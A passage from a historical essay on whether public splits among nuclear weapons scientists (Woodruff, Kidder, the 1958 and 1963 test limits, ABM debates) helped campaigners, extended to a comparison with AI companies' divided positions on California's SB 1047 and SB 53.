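Laboratory employees could not sign the pledge so easily. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, explained that for them, pledging not to work on SDI amounted to offering to resign. He and others instead wrote a milder letter, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked members to limit the programme to exploratory research. More than 2,100 current and former employees of government and industrial laboratories signed it. A few people did resign. Richard Ruquist had done defence research for 27 years when he left the contractor Sparta in 1987, after calculating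 that a missile shield would be inherently vulnerable. He became a visiting scientist at MIT and began research against SDI.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

The most senior dissenter at Livermore was Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's nuclear design work from 1980 and later all its defence programmes. He was responsible for the X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion in space to send beams of X-rays at enemy missiles. Woodruff was not a peace activist and supported the research, but he objected to what Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were telling officials about it.

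In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction, but Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it, and Woodruff did not.

A year later Teller told Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms negotiator, that a single laser the size of an executive desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. It would be an advanced version called Super-Excalibur, which nobody had tested. Woodruff drafted another letter, calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it, partly because the letter discussed budgets. Woodruff made his case to Nitze in person for about two hours, but he left nothing in writing.

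Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. By his account, Batzel then demoted him to entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no visible assignments. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California. Somebody mailed copies to a group of scientists who opposed SDI, and the Los Angeles Times reported the story that October in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Woodruff confirmed that the copies were genuine but called their release "totally inappropriate". He would not say which statements were false, because they were classified. A university memo released with the grievance suggested getting him to redraft it so that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

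Congressman George Brown asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, to look into the matter. Its report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), found that the laboratory's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, had been similar to most of the ones he criticised. In January 1984 Woodruff had written that two of the three measurements Teller cited were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which is if anything stronger than Teller's phrase. The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about who was right.

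GAO's finding supports Teller less than it appears to. Woodruff's memo had also warned that nobody could yet judge whether the laser would make a feasible weapon. The official forecasts gave no date for Super-Excalibur, and GAO did not check the claim about the desk-sized laser against laboratory records. Batzel had told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, agreed with him that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and said it still wasn't.

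Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore in the summer of 1988. "I put my money on Dr. Teller," he said, and he told scientists to fight out their disagreements inside the laboratory, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Herrington complained that opponents of SDI were using Woodruff, who replied that he didn't mind who used a sound technical assessment. Woodruff now led the laboratory's work on verifying arms treaties, but he thought people were subtly keeping information from him, and he had put his house up for sale in case he had to leave.

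Woodruff's case gave critics of SDI evidence that a laboratory director had discouraged written corrections to the president's advisers. They could not have produced this evidence themselves. It came out four years after the House passed the freeze, but even if it had come out earlier, it would not have been an argument for the freeze, since Woodruff wanted the research to continue.

### Ray Kidder's report

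Ray Kidder, who had designed nuclear weapons at Livermore, might have helped the freeze campaign in time. In February 1982 he asked a scientific committee of the University of California to examine whether keeping weapons reliable required tests. He wrote to the university's president in July, a few weeks before the first House vote. The university refused his request after months of prodding.

Five years later, in March 1987, Kennedy and five members of the House, including Armed Services Committee chairman Les Aspin, asked Batzel to make Kidder available for a study of the same question. By then the freeze campaign had faded, and its allies were pursuing narrower limits on testing. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel 1987) proposed a treaty that would generally limit tests to 1 kiloton but allow an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check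 reliability. Miller and two Livermore colleagues opposed even this proposal.

Batzel gave Kidder access to the materials he needed, but also had Miller write a separate report. Kidder finished *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) that October. He reviewed 14 warhead designs whose problems the laboratories often cited as proof that they needed tests, and concluded that these problems had little if any relevance to the weapons then in service. He thought the existing designs were robust enough for the country to rebuild them without test explosions. He recommended that the Energy Department start a programme to prepare for a test ban.

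Miller and colleagues answered that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after they entered service, and that tests had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. They admitted that engineers had fixed most faults without a test, but said the engineers could do so only because they had developed their judgement through testing. Without further tests, they said, that judgement might fade in as little as three to five years.

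The two sides disagreed most about whether a proven warhead could be copied. Kidder believed that the government could secure the right materials and do it. Livermore said that an exact copy was impossible because suppliers close, safety rules change and specifications always leave something out. Its best evidence came from recent tests of the W68 warhead, which it had remanufactured, and the newer W84. Both produced smaller explosions than experienced designers had predicted, and nobody could explain why. The laboratory also wanted to prepare for tighter limits, but its preparations included more nuclear tests.

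Members of Congress could now cite either of two conflicting reports from the same laboratory. Kidder seems to have escaped the treatment DeWitt received, perhaps because six members had asked for him by name. Members were still consulting him in July 1991, when he wrote *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. That December he estimated how many tests the laboratories would need to make specific warhead upgrades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*. His work came far too late for the freeze, but Congress had it when debating the 1992 moratorium.

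## Whether the splits gave nuclear campaigners leverage

Campaigners against nuclear testing got some of what they wanted in 1958, 1963 and 1992, and weapons scientists had disagreed openly before each of those decisions. This timing is necessary but not sufficient to show that the disagreement helped. If it did help, there should be evidence, preferably in private records from the time, that decision-makers used the dissenters' arguments. Governments should also have accepted limits less often when the industry was united.

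### Six decisions compared

| Decision | State of the split | Public protest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 moratorium | Open, and among the president's own advisers | Strong | Tests stopped for almost three years |
| 1963 treaty | Open, with Los Alamos for and Livermore mostly against | Strong for most of the preceding years | Senate approved, 80 to 19 |
| 1978 retreat | Both directors against a ban; three Los Alamos veterans dissented afterwards | Weak | No treaty |
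| 1983 freeze resolution | Managers and the Pentagon against, contractors silent, a few employees dissenting | Very strong | House approved, Senate refused, no freeze |
| 1992 moratorium | Managers against; Congress had Ray Kidder's dissenting report | Weak, though a smaller campaign lobbied Congress | Congress stopped most testing at once and the rest later |
| 1999 rejection | All three directors cautious, some more than others | Weak | Senate rejected the treaty, 48 to 51 |

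If a split counts only when a laboratory or a group of senior advisers openly broke with the rest of the industry, splits match the outcome of five of the six decisions. The industry was split in 1958 and 1963, when the government accepted a limit, and not in 1978, 1983 or 1999, when the government didn't accept one. The exception is 1992, when Congress imposed a limit without such a split. Strong protest matches four of the outcomes, because it did not produce a freeze in 1983 and was mostly absent in 1992. The president's wishes match only three, because Carter and Clinton wanted limits they didn't get, and Congress imposed the 1992 limit on Bush.

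Under a looser rule that counted individual employees, Kidder's report would make 1992 a split, but Hugh DeWitt's dissent at Livermore would also make 1983 one, so the score would still be five out of six. Reaching six would require counting Kidder and leaving out DeWitt. There is a decent case for that, since Kidder wrote at the request of members of Congress and DeWitt spoke only for himself, but such distinctions are easy to find once the results are known.

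Even a perfect match across the six cases would be weak evidence. A characteristic assigned at random to three of the cases would have a one-in-twenty chance of matching the three successes exactly. A historian who tried five unrelated characteristics would have a better than one-in-five chance of finding a perfect match. The cases also depend on each other, since the 1963 treaty grew out of talks that began in 1958, and the 1999 vote was about making the 1992 halt permanent.

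Six cases can still rule out simple claims, such as that a limit requires an enormous protest or always follows one. The freeze campaign drew enormous protests without winning the limit it asked for, and the 1992 limit came without protest on that scale. Determining whether a split changed anybody's mind requires evidence of what particular officials heard and said.

### What moved Eisenhower

The best-documented case is the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing. In *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged* (2008), the historian Lawrence Wittner attributes it mainly to public pressure. Polls in 1957 and 1958 found that 63 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Britons favoured a test ban. Secretary of State Dulles had written in 1955 that resisting the popular and diplomatic pressure for arms limits would lose the United States the good will of its allies and the support of many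 Americans.

Eisenhower talked the same way. When Teller and his colleagues came to promote clean bombs in June 1957, he told them the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". In August 1958, ten days before he offered to stop testing, he told Teller that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons.

Because these remarks were private, they are better evidence than memoirs, in which officials tend to credit themselves. But the president was about to disappoint Teller, so he had a reason to blame world opinion whatever he thought about testing.

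Eisenhower may have wanted a nuclear test ban all along. Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, concluded from government archives and private papers that he strongly desired one, to ease Cold War tensions and slow the arms race. Greene (2015), in *Captive of a Scientific-Technological Elite*, argued that a small group within the administration monopolised the technical advice he received and held him back from pursuing a ban for the first half of his presidency.

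The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) thinks Eisenhower needed more pressure. In his account, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the president was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as the "Atoms for Peace" proposal. Protest at home and abroad made his administration realise it would have to give a test ban top priority.

Eisenhower's conduct in 1956 is hard to reconcile with Greene's view that he strongly wanted a test ban. He never acted on a proposal for a testing moratorium that his closest advisers gave him during the election campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, he was unwilling to champion something that his opponent, Adlai Stevenson, had proposed first. Even if he did strongly want a ban, avoiding agreement with Stevenson mattered more to him. The episode also weakens the case for crediting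 public pressure, because the campaign for a ban had become an issue in a presidential election and made the president less willing to adopt one.

How much the scientific split mattered depends on the disputed question of whether Eisenhower already wanted a test ban or had to be forced into one. If he already wanted one, breaking Lewis Strauss's monopoly on advice removed the main obstacle. If he had to be forced, the scientists mattered less than the protesters and the Soviets.

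The events of spring 1958 suggest that political pressure and expert advice both mattered. On 24 March, Eisenhower would not overrule Strauss and the Pentagon, although Dulles pleaded for a gesture to world opinion. Within five weeks, the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests, and James Killian's new science committee had judged that stopping testing would protect the American lead. On 30 April, Dulles reported his disarmament advisers' view that the political losses from further tests would outweigh the "slight military gains". Eisenhower telephoned his agreement the next morning.

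Campaigners and Soviet diplomacy had caused the political losses. But whether the military gains were slight was a technical question, and Strauss and Teller would have answered it differently. Killian had spoken to Dulles's advisers four days before Dulles reported. This is the best evidence in any of the six cases that dissenting experts supplied part of the reasoning behind a decision. Without them, Dulles would have had to argue that world opinion was worth a serious military sacrifice, and he had just lost that argument in March.

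The split among scientists was less useful to campaigners once negotiations began. Snead (2008), in *Review of Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, summarises Greene's finding that the lack of scientific consensus kept Eisenhower from forming a coherent negotiating strategy. He could stop testing for a year on disputed advice because he could start again, but a treaty required him to decide whose estimates of Soviet cheating to believe.

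### What the freeze won without a split

Knopf's 1991 dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, identifies four ways in which a citizens' movement can affect policy. It can threaten politicians with electoral defeat. It can break up the elite consensus behind a president's policy or change the winning coalition in Congress. It can produce ideas that some officials find useful in their internal disputes. Finally, foreign governments, especially the Soviet government, can take up its demands in their public diplomacy. Dissenting insiders help most in Congress and in disputes among officials, while voters and foreign governments can press a president without them.

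The nuclear freeze campaign had wide public support. Cortright (2024) reports in *Peace Movements and Policy* that in 1982 a million people marched to Central Park in New York and more than 11 million voted for freeze referenda. Knopf concludes that this pressure never won a freeze but forced the Reagan administration to open arms talks earlier than it had intended. The administration had wanted to finish a huge modernisation of its nuclear weapons first.

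In a statistical analysis, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, even after accounting for other factors. Knopf also found that protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations started, though they could help a sympathetic president again when a treaty reached the Senate.

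This kind of influence is hard to judge, as in the case of intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Reagan proposed a "zero option" under which both sides would give up all such missiles, as European protesters had demanded. Wittner attributes the proposal to public pressure. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, disagreed at a discussion of Wittner's work. He said the administration had expected the Soviets to refuse and had made the proposal to win public support for deploying its own missiles.

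Riveles is probably right about the motive, and NATO did deploy the missiles in 1983. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating them. The Reagan administration had told the public for years that it wanted to eliminate these missiles, so it would have found it hard to refuse when Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, accepted. The protesters had changed what Reagan said, and this limited what he could do later. They did this without ever having the support of the weapons laboratories and contractors.

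Riveles also said that he and his colleagues responded to the movement daily, but that officials had wide latitude and worked to change public opinion themselves. The historian David Patterson, at the same event, thought the movement was only one of several important influences. Most of the scholars who credit the freeze with more influence, including Knopf and Cortright, were active in it.

### Khrushchev, Cuba and the end of the Cold War

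The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. Fear could explain the timing, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China may also have contributed. The split among American scientists does not explain it, because they had been arguing in public for six years by then, and the United States had been offering since 1959 to ban atmospheric tests, an offer Khrushchev accepted only in 1963.

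In the 1963 decision, the split could have mattered only in the Senate. Norris Bradbury and Harold Brown gave senators respectable grounds for ignoring Teller. It is impossible to say how many votes this won, but the consent of the Joint Chiefs, which Kennedy had secured by promising more underground tests, probably won more.

Western scientists may have had more influence in Moscow. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study contacts between Soviet and foreign scientists and activists. He concluded that these contacts were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Many came through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had discussed the danger of nuclear war since 1957.

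Good evidence is scarce. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), introducing a collection of research on Pugwash, wrote that remarkably little was known about the impact of such groups. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, drafted a report that attributed a new treaty on missile defences partly to informal talks between scientists. He had helped to organise those talks, so he was not an impartial judge. Some Soviet scientists with excellent access to leaders failed to persuade them. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov told Khrushchev that most of his planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people.

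The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that disarmament activism affects democracies far more than dictatorships. This is true of marches and referenda, but Evangelista's scientists needed a few receptive officials rather than crowds, and in a centralised state a few may be enough.

Soviet restraint by itself did not reliably change American policy. Khrushchev's halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 led to an American offer within five months. When Gorbachev halted testing in August 1985, Reagan refused to join him. Eisenhower had some interest in a test ban and advisers who told him it was safe. Reagan had neither, so we cannot tell which made the difference.

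Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing did have a delayed effect through Congress. In *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that a Soviet colleague, Evgeny Velikhov, suggested inviting outsiders to verify the halt. In July 1986, American seismologists working with a private environmental group set up a monitoring station near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Congressional supporters of a test ban were delighted that, after the deadlock over inspections in the 1960s, the Soviet government was admitting American instruments without a treaty.

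But Congress did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Von Hippel took part in these events and presents the moratorium as their outcome. The six-year gap suggests that the end of the Cold War was at least as important, since it removed the rival whose progress the laboratories had always cited. Kidder's estimate of the tests needed for warhead upgrades may have affected the law's terms, which allowed up to 15 more tests for reliability or safety.

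The Senate rejected a permanent test ban in 1999, when conditions were even calmer, so the end of the Cold War does not explain that vote. By then a Democratic president needed Republican votes. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *Ratification Premium* that presidents with dovish reputations must make larger concessions than hawks do to get arms control treaties approved. Their argument also fits Carter's troubles in 1978, and it would apply whether or not the laboratories were split.

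### How governments used dissenting scientists

The historian Paul Rubinson is much gloomier about the scientists' influence. His dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the American government kept adapting its response to scientists who favoured disarmament. It questioned the loyalty of some who made moral arguments. It answered technical arguments by promoting scientists with technical objections to disarmament. At other times it tried to co-opt its critics' arguments. Rubinson calls the result the "consistent defeat" of scientific dissent, and says the Cold War ended for reasons unrelated to scientists.

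Plenty of evidence supports him. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Linus Pauling in 1960 and asked whether communists had helped with his petition against testing. Strauss took over the critics' arguments by promoting clean bombs.

"Consistent defeat" is a fair description if the scientists' aim was nuclear disarmament, but it is too strong for those who wanted to end atmospheric tests, since the United States and the Soviet Union stopped theirs in 1963. David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements always ask for more than they can get, and that historians should look for policies that would be hard to explain without the protest.

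Rubinson's evidence weakens the idea that a split naturally helps campaigners. Eisenhower came to want a reason to stop testing, and the split gave him one. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and build a missile shield, and it had Teller's support. A split may do more to help officials act on their existing preferences than to change them.

### Whether protest widened the splits

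Protest can also divide an industry, as it did in the German drug companies. If protest divided weapons scientists and separately pushed governments towards limits, splits and limits would occur together even if no official listened to a dissenter.

Meyer thinks movements against nuclear weapons usually grow out of disputes among elites. Experts who disagree about nuclear policy normally keep the argument among themselves, because each faction expects to be heard. When one faction believes it has been shut out, it turns to the public for help, and a movement grows. His book on the nuclear freeze has a chapter called "The Defection of the Elite" (Meyer, 1990). But few of the experts who supported the freeze were still building weapons.

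The physicists' quarrel began before the protests against testing. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Rabi agreed with him, and Teller still held this against Rabi in 1958. The protests over fallout gave the existing factions something new to argue about and an audience.

The 1980s offer more signs that protest encouraged dissent. DeWitt's troubles began in 1979, before the freeze was a mass movement, but in February 1982, when the movement was spreading fast, Kidder asked for a review of the need for testing. According to a *Review of "Redefining Science"* (2017), Rubinson's later book shows that scientists whom policymakers had dismissed as unpatriotic found "new relevance" through the grassroots movement of the 1980s. Meyer himself accepts that causation runs in both directions.

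One way to separate the effect of expert dissent from that of public pressure is to look at cases where experts dissented and the public took no notice. Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb was secret, and President Harry Truman rejected it. The Los Alamos veterans who wrote to Carter in 1978 also failed, though they wrote too late for their letter to be a fair test of expert dissent alone.

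Missile defence is a better test, because the same experts made the same objections before and after the public became interested. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to deploy interceptors against Soviet missiles, although his science advisers had told him that the Soviets could easily defeat the system and would build more missiles in response.

The Defense Department then chose sites in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and other large cities. Some of the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and people living nearby feared an accidental explosion. Their protests made members of Congress curious about the system. In March 1968 two of the government's senior advisers, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, explained in Scientific American, in terms the members could follow, how decoys could confuse the system's radars.

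Richard Nixon's administration hurriedly moved the interceptors away from the cities, which should have satisfied suburban residents. But by then senators were interested in the scientists' objections, and the Foreign Relations Committee invited the critics to testify. Opinion in Congress kept moving against the system, and in 1969 its funding survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Nixon decided to trade the system away. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a 1974 protocol, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep one site with 100 interceptors.

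## How AI companies divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

When California tried to regulate advanced AI in 2024 and 2025, whole companies took opposite sides in letters to legislators and the governor, whereas weapons scientists who disagreed with their laboratories had mostly spoken for themselves. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in September 2024 and signed the second a year later. Anthropic wrote to him favourably about SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53, so one company breaking with others in the industry was clearly not enough to get a bill signed, though it is harder to say whether it helped.

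### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any AI model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models that companies made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The bill covered "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that did something criminal with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

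Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

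From 2026, each developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers to the state. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and ask how they planned to use it.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limit rose to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the fine could reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop what it was doing.

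### The companies' letters

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It agreed that AI might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that companies had too little incentive to prevent this. It mainly objected to the state deciding in advance what a safety protocol should contain. Anthropic had spent months writing its own protocol and had discovered many ambiguities when first applying it to a product. It thought that state officials who had never built an advanced AI model could easily require the wrong things.

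Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Each company would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but could choose what to put in it. If a defect in the protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted AI developers with the manufacturer of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. The manufacturer could not have prevented the attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

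After Wiener amended the bill in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the 21st that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He thought that companies like his could manage the burden. He accepted that the federal government might be better placed to regulate national security risks, but he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, later said that Anthropic came out in support. This slightly overstates Anthropic's position, because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

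On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that AI-assisted weapons were a matter for federal agencies, that separate state laws would produce a patchwork, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, he did not call any of the duties unworkable. His argument would apply equally to any state law on catastrophic AI risk.

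Google and Meta had written against the bill earlier. Local News Matters quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained of a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. The bill posed a real difficulty for Meta, which published its models' weights. The duty to shut a model down covered only the copies a developer controlled, but the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm, which is hard once strangers have downloaded the model.

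Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, backed the bill on 26 August. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. His motives were open to question. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) noted that he had earlier called for a six-month pause in AI development while continuing his own AI work, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals used. Microsoft reportedly stayed neutral.

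The business associations were more hostile than most of the companies. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies told Assembly members in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. After the bill passed, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto it and complained of unrealistic guarantees, untenable liability and "kill switches". Venture capital firms also campaigned against the bill.

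Some opponents claimed that large AI companies were behind SB 1047 and wanted it to suppress competition. This is hard to believe because three of the largest opposed it. The claim might still fit Anthropic or Musk, but the bill's $100 million threshold exempted most of the small companies they would have wanted to hurt.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on 15 August with Wiener's amendments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described the amendments as a response to various stakeholders, including Anthropic. The centre's political arm was a sponsor of the bill, and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Several of Anthropic's requests succeeded in 2024, and others that failed that year later appeared in SB 53.

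| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over some of its powers | No new regulator |
| Restrict penalties where no harm has occurred | Fines only for harm or imminent risk, but courts could still intervene earlier | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
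| After a catastrophe, judge the company partly by the quality of its protocol | Added | No comparable rule |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Dropped | Not included |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | Kept | Not included |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Kept in a simpler form | Contractors not covered |

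Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, another of Anthropic's requests. He changed developers' duty from giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to taking "reasonable care". Brookings, the Washington research institute, judged that the new standard was probably less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

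Some of the changes strengthened the bill. Developers would now have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, rather than send them to the regulator as the earlier version required. Anthropic had asked for the protocols to be public. Auditors would also have to follow binding rules. Anthropic had not asked for these rules, and Amodei worried that they might distract auditors from safety.

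Wiener made concessions to win Anthropic's consent, and the bill's supporters got little in return. In July the company had promised its support only if it got every change it wanted, and had warned that with fewer it "may or may not" support the bill. Amodei told Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic wanted, and the company's letter about it was lukewarm.

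Anthropic also had no way to bring the rest of the industry with it. It was a medium-sized company with larger competitors, and had nothing like the power of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1963. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the committee adopted the changes. But not all the concessions were for Anthropic's benefit. Academics, start-ups and open-source developers had complained too, and Calvin presents the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as protection for open-source developers.

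### A dispute among AI scientists

The best-known AI researchers were as divided as the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 and thought it close to the minimum the risks called for. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it and thought the fear of catastrophe far-fetched. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would damage open-source development and academic research. Andrew Ng, also of Stanford, wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. The business lobby agreed with Ng, and CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* said the state should prohibit certain applications and punish bad actors.

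Money may have influenced the opponents, since Meta employed LeCun, Li had just co-founded a start-up, and Ng invested in AI companies. Hinton, by contrast, had left Google the year before so that he could speak freely. But all three opponents were distinguished scientists, and many of their colleagues agreed with their arguments. A governor without technical training had no obvious reason to prefer Hinton's judgement to Li's.

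Eisenhower had faced a similar problem with Teller and Bethe, but by 1960 those two disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions. The AI scientists disagreed about whether the central danger was real, and no experiment in 2024 could have settled the question. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) credited SB 1047 with stimulating debate about safety, innovation and the proper role of state governments, but the debate produced no consensus for Newsom to follow.

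### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Democrats had large majorities in both houses and in the state, so the most awkward opponents for Newsom were probably other Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, both opposed the bill. On 15 August members of California's congressional delegation took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto it if it passed. Four days later the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained.

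Newsom was wary before most of this happened. In May 2024 he told an AI conference at Berkeley that California could end up in a perilous position if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". So the companies' letters in late August cannot have caused his doubts, although their lobbyists may have been talking to his staff for months.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

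Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating potential national security risks, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. On this question, his published reasoning was much closer to Amodei's letter than to Kwon's.

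But Newsom's stated reasons do not explain very well why he later signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it leaves out even more of the small developers he said he was worried about. If that had been his decisive objection in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. A better explanation is that he disliked the burden SB 1047 imposed and the opposition it drew, and could accept an imperfect threshold in a law that demanded much less.

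### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on how to regulate frontier models: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of companies' safety practices. The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

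Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The bill requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each company decides what its framework contains. Each time a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

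The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees responsible for safety from retaliation if they report serious dangers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and publish basic information about the model.

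SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism, annual audits or checks on cloud customers. Most importantly, it does not forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done if the developer had found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires the company to explain how it makes such decisions, and the company can be fined if it breaks its own rules. The fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

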